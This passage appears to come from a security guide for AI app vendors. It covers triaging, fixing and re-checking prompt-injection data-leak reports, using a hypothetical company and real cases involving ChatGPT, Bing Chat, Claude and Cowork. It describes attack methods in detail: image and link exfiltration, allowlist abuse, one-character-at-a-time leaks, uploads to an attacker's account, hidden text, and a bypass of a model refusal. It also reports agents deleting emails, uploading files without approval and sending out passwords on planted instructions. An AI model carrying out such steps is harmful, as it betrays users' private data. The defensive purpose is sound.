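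Both studies predate the use of language models to search for flaws, and open-source maintainers now describe much faster rediscovery. In April 2026, Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using these models were reporting the same flaw during the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a fix. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) said the next day that the Linux kernel's maintainers were getting duplicates within a few days, and Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a file-sharing program, gets more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs.

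These impressions come from a mailing list and concern programs whose code anyone can give to a model. Most consumer AI apps have private code, so their rates could be lower. But an outsider can test an app's behaviour by typing into it, and a model can suggest what to try.

Bagnall also warns that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a published patch, which puts people who have not yet installed the patch in more danger. This matters more for a phone app that people update themselves than for a website that the vendor can update for everyone at once.

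Quillfern can use these rates in its calculation. Suppose its estimate of 30 a month after launch assumes a 10% chance that an attacker knows about the leak, and losses of 300 a month if one does. At a 1% chance, close to the RAND figure for 90 days, fixing the leak after launch costs 56. At 20%, close to the Android figure for three months, it costs 147. If somebody has already published the flaw, Quillfern should assume that attackers know about it, which raises the cost to 531. ChatGPT's image leak, for example, was already public when Rehberger demonstrated the theft of email through plugins.

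## Choosing a fix that survives the next feature

The $20,000 that Quillfern would spend on an early fix is good value only if the company has to spend it once. A fix that screens uploaded files doesn't screen web pages, so the team would need another for browsing and probably another for email. How long a fix lasts depends mostly on which part of the app the vendor changes.

### Where a fix can go

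An attack succeeds only if a hostile instruction gets in, the model follows it, the model can reach something private, and the private text gets out. A vendor can intervene at any of these points.

Changing the model can leave gaps in its protection, though it seems the natural fix because the model is what the attack tricks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether written confidentiality rules stop an agent from leaking a secret when it reads hostile content. A rule against revealing the secret "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. With a rule that named specific behaviours but left out the general clause, the rate was 48.8%. Attackers can look for such gaps. Willison describes an attack in which Zenity Labs tried to make the programming tool Cursor steal an access key. Models often refuse such requests, so Zenity Labs hid text that told Cursor to look for a "rotten apple"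 and explained what one looked like.

The same study found that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model accessed through OpenAI's developer interface leaked up to 100% of the time. The researchers could not tell what caused the difference. With only 48 trials, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still be as high as 7%.

A filter on an input channel is meant to catch the instruction before the model acts on it. A separate detector in the study caught every reworded attack without a false alarm. That is a strong result, though real attackers will keep trying new wordings. The filter must also be able to read the text. The browser company Brave hid instructions in a screenshot as text that people could not see, and a filter that examines only typed text would miss them. Each new type of input needs its own filter or a connection to the existing one.

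Limiting the private data a model can reach makes a successful attack less harmful. Quillfern could, for example, withhold saved memories from any conversation that includes an uploaded document. Willison similarly advises programmers to let AI tools see only passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits. Restricting data this way works for every input channel, but it can't protect the current conversation, because the model needs it to answer. Vendors also tend to give models more private data, as OpenAI did when it brought material from past conversations into new chats.

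The remaining option is to close an output route, which protects against input channels that don't exist yet. Strangers' text can currently enter Quillfern only when a user pastes it, and data can leave through either an automatic image or a clicked link, so there are 1 × 2 = 2 attack paths. Once Quillfern adds uploads, web pages and email, there will be 4 × 2 = 8. A perfect filter on uploads would remove two of the eight. Blocking outside images would remove four, and Quillfern can do that today, before three of the input channels exist. The other four paths all require the victim to click a link.

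Blocking images won't protect Quillfern if it later adds another way for data to leave, such as web page previews, which would open four new paths at once. Most of the failures below happened because the vendor added a new route like this or had not fully closed the original one.

### How Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI first handled the image leak

Microsoft used a Content Security Policy, a type of rule that web browsers already enforce. A website sends the browser a list of the addresses that may supply images and other material, and the browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere. Rehberger reported the Bing Chat leak on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the leak, according to Embrace The Red. A later post on the same blog dates the fix to May, so Microsoft may have deployed it before telling him. When he repeated his earlier attacks, they no longer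 worked. He found a new policy that allowed images from only four Bing addresses, which the chatbot needed for things like displaying pictures it had created. Microsoft may have made other changes that he couldn't see.

The browser applies this rule after the model has written its reply, so the attacker's wording makes no difference. Rehberger's demonstration used a hostile web page, but the rule would have blocked the same image if the instruction had come from a file or an email. But the rule covered only Bing Chat. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes a variant of the leak that Microsoft later had to fix in another product.

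In July 2023, Anthropic made a smaller change, replacing Claude's automatic image loading with a "Show Image" button. Embrace The Red calls the fix imperfect but agrees that it stops the automatic leak. Like Microsoft's rule, the button works for any input channel. On Quillfern's scale, it would reduce the leak from High to Medium once uploads launch, because the victim would have to click. But users who click to see a picture may not realise that its address contains their conversation.

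OpenAI declined to change anything in April but added a check called url_safe that December. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT website sent the image's address to an OpenAI service, which classified it as safe or unsafe. Outsiders could not see how url_safe made its decisions, though they can read any website's Content Security Policy.

The ChatGPT website triggered the check, so OpenAI had to add the same step to every other version of ChatGPT. Rehberger found that it had not done so in the iPhone app, and he later wrote that the Mac app lacked the check too. On his blog, Embrace the Red, he suggested running the check on OpenAI's servers, which would have protected every version at once. He guessed that OpenAI had avoided this so that replies could appear on screen as the model produced them.

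The other gap was that url_safe still approved some images on his own server. He set up a separate image for each letter and digit, and the check approved nine of the 36. It accepted the one for "a" but not the one for "d", for no reason he could see. He got ChatGPT to spell out "hi" in his server's log by having it load one image after another. He thought OpenAI could limit this trick by allowing only a few images in each reply.

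### Allowlists with the wrong addresses on them

Microsoft's rule is an allowlist, a list of the only addresses an app may contact. It fails if an attacker can collect data at any address on the list. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* shows that Google's chatbot already had a policy blocking outside images in 2023, and that Rehberger bypassed it.

Willison has collected more recent examples. The email app Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can save text included in its web address, so a hostile email could make the app submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Google's programming tool Antigravity limited its built-in browser to an allowlist that included webhook.site by default, a service that lets anyone record incoming requests. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, could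 reach Anthropic's servers, so attackers could make it upload those files to their own account there.

When reviewing these lists, it is more useful to check whether an outsider can receive, store or forward anything at an address than whether the company that owns it is reputable. A reviewer who relied on reputation might have approved Google's and Anthropic's domains. Checking what outsiders can do rules out many popular services, and someone has to repeat the check whenever a listed service adds a feature.

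Willison calls finding safe domains "a tricky proposition", though it is much easier when the list is short. Bing Chat needed images from only four addresses, while a browsing agent may need to visit thousands of sites that its vendor has never examined.

### Loading only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (28 January 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's server. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

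OpenAI decided to check the exact address instead of the site. It runs a crawler, a program that explores public web pages like a search engine and records their addresses. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT automatically loads an address only if the crawler has already recorded it. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation.

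Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model write an image address ending in the user's phone number. The model has just made up that address, so the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded it, and the image does not load. This is true however the instruction arrived and however persuasive it was. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the change to around August 2025 and calls it a significant improvement. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address the user types as safe for that conversation, which is reasonable because the user chose it.

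OpenAI promises only that its check will stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL. A public page may still contain false information or hostile instructions, and the company describes the check as one of several layers of protection.

Even the narrow promise has an exception, which OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges, according to Embrace The Red. An attacker can publish one fixed page for each letter and digit and wait for the crawler to record them all. A hidden instruction then tells the model to visit the pages in the order that spells out the secret, so the data leaks even though every address is public.

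Each visit in this leak can carry at most log₂ k bits, where k is the number of addresses the attacker has. A random password of twelve lower-case letters and digits contains 12 × log₂ 36, or about 62 bits. The original image leak could send it in one request. With 36 fixed addresses the attacker needs 12 visits, and with the nine that url_safe approved, at least 20. Rehberger points out that an attacker could also prepare thousands of addresses and assign a word to each, which would make ordinary text much faster to send.

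In practice the attack is harder than this, because the model has to follow the code correctly and the visits may reach the server out of order. A browser may also reuse a saved copy of a page instead of requesting it again. Rehberger suggests building on this reuse by storing each response for a few minutes, or by stopping the agent from visiting an address twice in one session. An attacker with several pages for each letter could partly get around both measures.

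The check therefore protects long documents well but short secrets much less. Copying a 2,000-character message one character at a time takes 2,000 visits, which OpenAI could easily notice, but copying a four-digit code takes only four visits.

A small company is unlikely to run its own web crawler. Quillfern does not need one to fix this leak, because its users have little use for pictures from unknown servers. A browser rule that blocks all such pictures would be cheaper and would leave no fixed image addresses for an attacker to use.

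### The letter trick in ChatGPT and Claude

Two later attacks used the same idea as Rehberger's letter images. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes one of them, ZombieAgent, which the security firm Radware used to get past an earlier OpenAI restriction on addresses. ChatGPT could still open addresses that differed by a single added letter or digit, so the attack sent data out one character at a time. In response, OpenAI tightened the rules for links found in email.

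The other attack concerned web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to read web pages. As Willison (2025) described it that September, Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier search or fetch results. Anthropic warned developers that some risk remained. Willison tried the consumer version of Claude and concluded that attackers could not use the tool to steal data.

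In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a website could extract a user's personal details from Claude through the links it followed (Willison, 2026). Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and each page offered further links for the next letter. He put instructions on the site telling Claude to find the user's profile by following the links, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot.

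Claude followed its rule throughout. It never wrote an address, but it chose between addresses the attacker had written, and those choices encoded the data. The weakness was visible in the 2025 description, which permitted addresses from earlier fetch results. An attacker could therefore add addresses to Claude's list by putting them on a page Claude fetched. OpenAI's crawler makes this harder because a site that generates new pages during a conversation must get them recorded first.

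Anthropic stopped web_fetch from opening links inside pages it had fetched. The company did not pay Paul, saying it had already identified the problem internally. The fix makes research harder for Claude, because research normally involves following links from one page to the next, and the user or a search must now supply each address.

### Lockdown Mode and the HTML preview

Some users would give up more features than this for better protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for them on 13 February. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. When it is on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones and does not show images from the web. The setting also turns off deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and stops code written in the Canvas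 editor from using the network. Fixed rules enforce these limits, so an attacker can't get past them by persuading a model.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting of that name targets the last stage of an attack, when data leaves. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. The setting does not affect memory, file uploads, or network access in OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and it is not guaranteed to stop data from escaping.

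Willison (2026) approved of the fixed rules but pointed out that the setting's existence implies ChatGPT's defaults don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, described the setting as worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what they work on. The trade-off is reasonable for a journalist protecting a source, but everyone else still has the weaker default protection.

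In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode and also gave ChatGPT a way to preview web pages written in a chat. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, points out that these HTML previews were not on the published list of features that Lockdown Mode restricts. OpenAI did isolate each preview from the rest of ChatGPT by running it inside two nested frames, and it replaced the browser's function for opening new windows with one that asked the user first.

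The security firm Check Point found that the frames' underlying permissions still allowed new windows to open and to escape the frames' restrictions. A page could create another frame containing the browser's original function and use it to open a window outside both the preview's limits and Lockdown Mode.

The consequences varied between versions of ChatGPT. Duggan (2026) reports in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* that in the older desktop app, a malicious custom GPT could send out the whole chat history while the victim simply talked to it. In a web browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. An attacker could also use the window to show a fake update or login page. Check Point described no real attacks.

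OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed both permissions from the outer frame. This was a better fix than the approval prompt, which guarded one way of opening a window but missed another. Without the permission, a page can't open a window by any method. OpenAI made the change on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, and Check Point confirmed that its technique had stopped working.

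The preview also had a separate flaw that could let an attacker use a shared ChatGPT link to take over the account of someone who clicked the preview. The Hacker News reports that Parameter Labs published this flaw a week before Check Point published its findings. A team that looked only for Check Point's trick would probably have missed it.

Lockdown Mode works partly by switching off a list of features, so a new feature stays on unless somebody adds it to the list. It would be safer to block every outbound request from a conversation until someone approves the feature that makes it. This would annoy developers, because new features would fail in testing until they asked for approval. But the security team would learn about each new output route from that failure, before any user could lose data through it. Embrace The Red raises a related problem, that developers may not know their company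 has a check and may build something that doesn't use it. Blocking requests by default would help with that too.

### Reviewing a fix before closing the report

A fix review is a final check of whether the change solves the whole problem. For the image leak, the review covers the vendor's other apps, the other ways data can leave, a test to rerun later, and a retest by the reporter.

Output routes are the hardest part to list because some don't look like network features. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a way out of the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code, through which a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files. The team should ask the engineers who run the network what leaves it, and compare their answer with the features that product managers know about.

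Data can also leave through another product. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Willison explains that although the email went only to the user, it could contain external images, and opening it sent data to the attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. PromptArmor found a similar problem with AI agents that reply through messaging apps such as Telegram. These apps may fetch a preview of any link in a message, so a link can leak data without anyone clicking it.

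OpenAI warns administrators of organisations using Lockdown Mode against letting ChatGPT make changes in other apps unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. This suggests a good general test, which is to count any action as an output route if a stranger can observe its effect. Posting a comment or sending a calendar invitation would count, even if neither loads a web address.

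Suppose Quillfern has a phone app and a desktop app as well as its website, and has just added a browser rule that blocks outside images. The team plants a made-up secret in a test account and tries each route in each app. The results might look like this:

| Output route | Website | Phone app | Desktop app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | Blocked | Loads automatically | Blocked |
| Link in a reply | Opens after a click | Opens after a click | Opens after a click |
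| Preview of a link | No such feature | Loads automatically | No such feature |
| Image in a conversation sent by email | Loads when someone opens the email | Loads when someone opens the email | No such feature |

The reporter tested only the website, where the fix works. The phone app does not display replies in a web page, so the browser rule does not apply there, and the app's link previews can also send data out automatically. Quillfern should keep the report open until it has dealt with both problems and with the emailed images. If it decides to leave links clickable because users want them, and to show the full address before opening one, it should record that decision and the remaining risk so that nobody later assumes the whole leak is fixed.

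The team also needs a regression test, an automatic check that the flaw has not come back. Repeating the full attack is a poor test because it worked in only 1 of 20 attempts on Quillfern Deep. If the true rate is 5%, an unfixed app would pass a 20-attempt test about 36% of the time.

Testing the output route directly, as the reporter did for image loading, is much more reliable. The team has the app display a reply containing an image from Quillfern's test server, then checks the server's log. If a request arrives, the fix has failed. Because the test doesn't involve a model, one run in each app is nearly conclusive, and the team can repeat it with every release. To show with similar confidence that a change to the model had reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%, the team would need about 380 attempts with no successes, and would have to start again after each model update.

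Quillfern should keep the full attack as a second test and run it with several wordings on all its models. If the attack succeeds, the team has missed a route. Repeated failures are weaker evidence that every route is closed, for the reasons above.

Finally, before closing the report, the team asks the reporter to try the fix. It should say what it changed and which apps the change covers, and invite the reporter to look for a way around it. Repeating the old attack is useful, but it doesn't show whether a new one would succeed. Rehberger's retest of Bing Chat, for instance, showed only that his earlier attacks had stopped working. When he looked for ways around url_safe, he found both the missing iPhone check and the letter trick on the first morning. OpenAI could have learned about both by asking him to try the check before releasing it.

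## Checking open reports before a new input type launches

Quillfern has fixed the image leak on its website and recorded the risks it decided to accept. That record is useful only if the people launching file uploads read it. In January 2026, Anthropic released a product that could send users' files to an attacker through a flaw a researcher had reported eleven weeks earlier.

### From Claude's sandbox to Cowork

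Claude can write and run code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox, sealed off from the rest of the system. In 2025 Anthropic let the sandbox make network requests, by default only to a short allowlist meant for downloading software packages. Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API, which other companies' programs use to reach Claude.

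Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how an attacker could steal a user's conversation through Anthropic's Files API, which stores documents. Every request to the Files API carries a key that identifies an account. The attacker hides an instruction in a document, along with the key to their own account. When the victim asks Claude to summarise the document, Claude looks up the victim's last conversation, saves it as a file and uploads it to the attacker's account with that key. The sandbox allows the request because it is going to Anthropic. One upload can hold up to 30 megabytes, far more than an image address can.

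The attack worked on Rehberger's first try. Claude then refused for some time, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious, until he surrounded the request with harmless code. Claude's training therefore gave users some protection, but the network rules didn't protect them at all.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying it was a model safety issue and out of scope. He disagreed, writing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." By 30 October Anthropic had told him that such flaws are in scope and that closing the report was a process mistake. He had also suggested fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the user's own account.

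Anthropic launched Cowork, its agent for working with a user's files, as a research preview on 12 January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same route worked there. In the demonstration, the victim attaches a folder of property documents and uploads a Word file that poses as a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. The file also contains a second set of instructions in white one-point text. Cowork then uploads the largest document it can find, a loan estimate with partial social security numbers, to the attacker's account without ever asking for approval. PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test.

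In March the security firm Oasis Security reported an attack that didn't require the victim to open a hostile file. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes the three flaws it combined. First, a link that opened Claude with a question already typed in could also include text that Claude would read but the user couldn't see. Second, claude.com would forward visitors to any other site, so an attacker could buy a Google ad that displayed Claude's real address. Once the victim clicked the ad, which looked like an ordinary search result, and pressed Enter, a third flaw let the attacker take data out through the Files API.

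Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* describes a flaw that made the desktop app submit a question from a link as soon as the user clicked it, without the user pressing Enter. Another researcher had already reported the flaw when Oasis did, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.1.2321.

| Published | Where the instruction came from | What the attacker could take | What the victim did |
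|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A document in Claude chat | A past conversation | Asked for a summary |
| 14 January 2026 | A document in Cowork | Files in an attached folder | Attached the folder and asked Cowork to use the document |
| 18 March 2026 | A link to Claude chat | Past conversations and memories | Clicked and pressed Enter |
| After 18 March 2026 | A link to the desktop app | The same, and local files if the user had installed a popular extension | Clicked |

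All four attacks can use the Files API, so closing that route would have stopped the theft of conversations in each, however the attacker inserted the instruction.

### What Anthropic changed, and when

Two days after PromptArmor's demonstration, TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine (the simulated computer in which it runs code) and how the machine interacts with the API. On 25 May Anthropic published an engineering post about its sandboxes that included the finished change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), a proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only requests that carry the machine's own session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Rehberger had suggested a very similar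 fix in October.

InfoQ gives no date for the change. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a post on a personal blog, dates a partial patch to mid-February, but that date is unconfirmed. By Anthropic's account, the route is closed in Cowork, and the fix arrived between mid-January and late May.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw in ordinary Claude chat, where Rehberger found it. Luz wrote in March that Anthropic had fixed the hidden text in links and was still working on the other two flaws, and Oasis kept that wording when it updated the page on 27 May. In its later paper on the desktop app, Oasis reports that Anthropic has dealt with the advertising trick, but Oasis still describes the Files API route in the present tense. InfoQ describes the proxy only in Cowork. Anthropic could tell users in one sentence whether the flaw is fixed in ordinary chat.

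Anthropic had a fair reason for not simply removing its API from Cowork's list of allowed domains. InfoQ explains that Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where it would have needed Anthropic's servers to reach the model. A simple filter can see which domain a request is going to, but the key that identifies the account is inside the encrypted request, so Anthropic had to build something that could read it. This explains some of the delay in Cowork, but less of the delay in ordinary chat, where Anthropic could presumably have removed its API from the sandbox's list while it worked on a better fix.

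Outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Anthropic looked at Rehberger's report before launching Cowork. The company had already accepted the report as valid, so it may have known about the route and decided that a warning was enough. It may also have overlooked the route. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* notes that Anthropic had boasted of building Cowork in about a week and a half. The report was about seven times that old by launch day.

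### Asking users to watch for attacks

Anthropic did warn users about prompt injection when it announced Cowork, and called agent safety "still an active area of development in the industry", as quoted in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026). It added that the risks were not new with Cowork, but that some users would be encountering them for the first time. The help page advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files such as financial documents, and to monitor it for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection.

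Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) argues more broadly that agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, so holding them back means giving up more and more useful work. Anthropic concludes that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks, provided that it can make the products safe, and that engineers should concentrate on limiting how much damage a failure can do.

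Willison accepted that the warnings were honest, but he did not think it fair to ask people who aren't programmers to spot "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agreed and added that Anthropic was encouraging people to let Cowork tidy their desktops while telling them to keep sensitive files away from it.

PromptArmor's demonstration is good evidence for Willison's side. The hostile text was invisible, and the only sign of the theft was a command that the user could expand and read on screen. That command showed an upload to Anthropic, whose product they were using, so they would have had to know that the key in it belonged to somebody else to recognise the theft.

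Anthropic's own data are also evidence against relying on users' vigilance. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, approved about 93% of its permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But Anthropic also found that users, who were mostly programmers, paid less attention to each request as the number grew. By May, Anthropic's position was close to Willison's. InfoQ reports that the company now matches the strength of the sandbox to how well the user can supervise the agent, so Cowork gets a stronger one than Claude Code.

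A warning on a preview is still reasonable for flaws that nobody has found yet, because people who sign up early can decide whether to accept that kind of risk. The warning is much harder to defend when the vendor already knows about a specific attack route and users have no way to learn of it.

### The pre-launch check

A vendor can catch cases like this by checking its old reports against each new feature before release. The team lists what the app can read, reach and send with the new feature, marks the combinations that did not exist before, and rescores every old report that involves one of them. Someone with the authority to delay the launch then reviews the results.

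Since the last fix, Quillfern has made a small addition to its plan for file uploads. The model will read spreadsheets by running code in a sandbox, which will be able to contact one outside supplier of software packages. The phone app no longer loads outside images or link previews, but data can still leave if a user clicks a link in a reply. It can also leave if someone opens a conversation sent by email, because Quillfern did not block outside images in those emails.

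| | In the app today | Added by file uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Input channels a stranger can write to | Pasted text | Uploaded files |
| Private data | The current conversation and saved memories | Uploaded documents |
| Output routes | A clicked link, and an image in an emailed conversation | The sandbox's connection to the package supplier |

The upload feature adds something to every row, although the product team thinks of it as a new input. Today there are 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of input, data and output. After launch there will be 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, so 14 are new. Five of those 14 don't involve a hostile file, so a team that tested only hostile files would miss them. For example, pasted text could make the model send an uploaded contract out through the sandbox.

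Next, the team should review its old reports, including those still open and those closed as "won't fix", out of scope, low severity or not reproducible. A report's label is a poor guide to its importance. Rehberger's report was mislabeled for five days, and it was no longer closed when Cowork launched, so a search of only closed reports could have missed it.

For each report, the team finds the reason for the original decision and checks whether it will still hold after the launch. In March 2026, for example, the security firm Armadin reported that it could run commands with full privileges inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic rejected the report four days later because the attacker would already need to be running code on the victim's computer, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That was reasonable at the time, since such an attacker can do plenty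 of harm without Cowork. But Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) explains that since July the sandbox has run on Anthropic's servers by default. The move may have made Armadin's attack irrelevant for most users, or it may have changed who could carry out a similar one. Either way, the March decision was based on a setup that is no longer the default, so someone should review the report again.

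Quillfern finds five reports that the launch could affect and tests them on a version of the app with uploads switched on. It rates them on the scale from its earlier triage.

| Report | Earlier outcome | Result with a real upload | New rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction sends the conversation out through an image. | Fixed in replies. Emailed conversations left as a known risk. | No image loads in any app. Images still load in emailed conversations. | Medium. Someone has to email the conversation and open it. | Remove outside images from the emails before launch. |
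| A hidden instruction puts the conversation into the address of a link. | Low, won't fix. | Worked in 5 of 20 attempts. | Medium. The victim has to click. | Launch, with the full address shown before a link opens. The head of product accepts the remaining risk for 90 days. |
| In Quillfern's separate tool for programmers, the sandbox can upload files to anyone's account at the package supplier. | Out of scope, as a problem with the model. | Worked in 2 of 20 attempts. | High. The victim only has to ask about a file. | Do not launch with the sandbox's connection switched on. |
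| A reply contained what looked like a stranger's home address. | Unrated and still open. | No test needed. Quillfern's records show that no user had ever entered the address. | None. The model made it up. | Close the report and tell the reporter how the team checked. |
| A hidden instruction makes a summary praise a product. | Content issue. | Worked in 12 of 20 attempts. | Content issue. | The content team takes it on. It does not delay the launch. |

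The third report is the most important and the easiest to miss. It concerns another product, and whoever closed it treated it as a question about the model's behaviour. The upload team found it because the sandbox's connection appeared both in the report and on their list of output routes. Searching for "uploads" or "images" would not have turned it up. Two successes in 20 attempts is weak reassurance, because the true rate could be as high as 30% and the attacker chooses the wording.

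The same exercise would probably have revealed the Files API route before Cowork launched. Cowork added local folders to the private data. Like Claude chat, it could receive hostile documents, and it could also contact Anthropic's API. One valid report described both hostile documents and the API route, and the team could have repeated Rehberger's test by putting one document in an attached folder.

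Claudy Day would have been harder to catch, because nobody had publicly described the invisible text in links. A list of input channels that included link parameters might have led someone to test them, but the tester would not have known from the list what to look for. The whole sequence started when Anthropic gave an existing feature a network connection, which is a new output route. Vendors should therefore also run the check when they add output routes or new private data, and repeat it after a redesign such as moving a sandbox to different computers.

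### Who can delay a launch

The check achieves little if the product team can ignore its result. Quillfern's head of security can delay a release while any open report is rated High. Only the chief executive can overrule that decision, and must give a reason in writing. A Medium report does not stop the launch, but a named person has to accept the risk, and that acceptance expires after 90 days. Quillfern must then fix the link leak or have somebody accept the risk again.

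Product teams can fairly complain that security staff may delay launches too often, because security staff get blamed for a leak but get little credit for a popular feature. If that happens, product teams will start to describe new features as small changes to avoid the check. A fixed rule about which severity ratings stop a launch helps with both problems, because people then argue about facts that determine the rating, such as whether the victim has to click, rather than about how worried they feel. The person who owns the launch date should not also decide whether a flaw is serious enough to move it.

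The cost of this check is modest. If Quillfern has 300 old reports, sorting them at three minutes each takes 15 hours, and retesting 20 of them at two hours each takes another 40. At $150 an hour, those 55 hours cost $8,250. By comparison, a 30% chance of forgetting the image leak alone would add $24,000 to Quillfern's expected costs. Later checks should be quicker if each report already lists its input channel, data, output route and the condition that would change its rating.

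### Published attack tests

Rescoring old reports finds only flaws that somebody has already reported. To look for others, a vendor can attack the new feature before release. Anthropic published the results of one such test in August 2025, when it was about to let 1,000 paying subscribers try an extension that allowed Claude to control the Chrome browser. Its staff wrote 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and an early version of Claude deleted them without asking.

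The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections, which included limits on which sites Claude could visit and a requirement to confirm risky actions. With the protections, the rate fell to 11.2% when Claude worked without step-by-step approval. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attacks, such as instructions hidden in a page's code, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

Publishing the unflattering 11.2% figure was useful because anyone deciding whether to join the pilot could see that roughly one in nine targeted attacks still worked. That rate is high for a product that can read a logged-in user's email. It supports a small pilot but would have been a poor basis for a general release.

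Later numbers are much lower. The Cloud Security Alliance cites Anthropic's estimate of about 1% after its defences, and argues that a successful attack is a statistical certainty across thousands of daily sessions. That doesn't quite follow, because the 1% is the share of attacks that succeed, and most sessions contain no attack. If one session in 10,000 does, a 1% success rate means one successful attack per million sessions. The Alliance's conclusion may still hold for a product with many millions of sessions, or one that attackers target heavily.

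In the test of Claude Code that Willison discussed in August 2026, all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.4%. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If we count scenarios instead of attempts, the true rate could be as high as 4%, even if future attacks resemble the ones in the test.

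The attacks used in a test may not resemble those used outside it. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 1 September that a researcher had got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by having it summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed. A tool can have a very low attack success rate in testing and still be vulnerable, because a researcher needs to find only one attack that the test's designers didn't think of. Readers should therefore treat a very low rate as evidence that known attacks have become difficult, and ask who chose the scenarios and whether the attackers could adjust their wording after each failure.

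An internal exercise at Anthropic showed a different limit. According to InfoQ, a colleague tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a plausible instruction that included collecting passwords for Amazon's cloud service and sending them to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Claude had little reason to treat it as an attack. Blocking the outgoing connection would have kept the passwords from being sent, no matter who gave the instruction.

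Quillfern should therefore report its direct tests of output routes separately from its tests of the model. The percentages from the model tests apply only to the wordings tried on that model that week.

### Launching while some doubt remains

Testing can't show that uploads are safe, so Quillfern also has to decide how to release them. It could start with a private bounty or a small pilot, leave uploads off by default, reduce network access, or give staff a switch to turn the feature off. These measures limit different things, and vendors often combine them.

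In a private bounty, the vendor invites selected researchers to attack the feature before customers get it. Nobody's real data is at risk, and the researchers will try things that the vendor's own staff would not. However, few people take part, and vendors often require silence. Quillfern should invite the people whose old reports it has just reopened. They already understand the app, and the person who reported the image leak named file uploads as the feature to worry about.

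A small pilot limits how many people a flaw can hurt, but it is much worse at revealing the flaw. Suppose 1,000 people use uploads for 30 days, and on any given day one user in 100,000 opens a hostile file. The chance that anyone in the pilot opens one is about 26%. If the attack works 30% of the time, the chance of at least one theft is about 9%, and the victim would probably not notice it. A month without reported thefts is therefore not a reason to expand the pilot.

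Anthropic first offered Cowork only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Willison records that the company opened it to $20 subscribers on 16 January, two days after PromptArmor's demonstration and on the same day that TechNadu reported Anthropic's plans for a fix. Expanding a pilot before fixing a known leak gives up most of the protection the pilot was meant to provide. A vendor can avoid this by writing down the conditions for expansion before the pilot begins, including that no open report is rated High.

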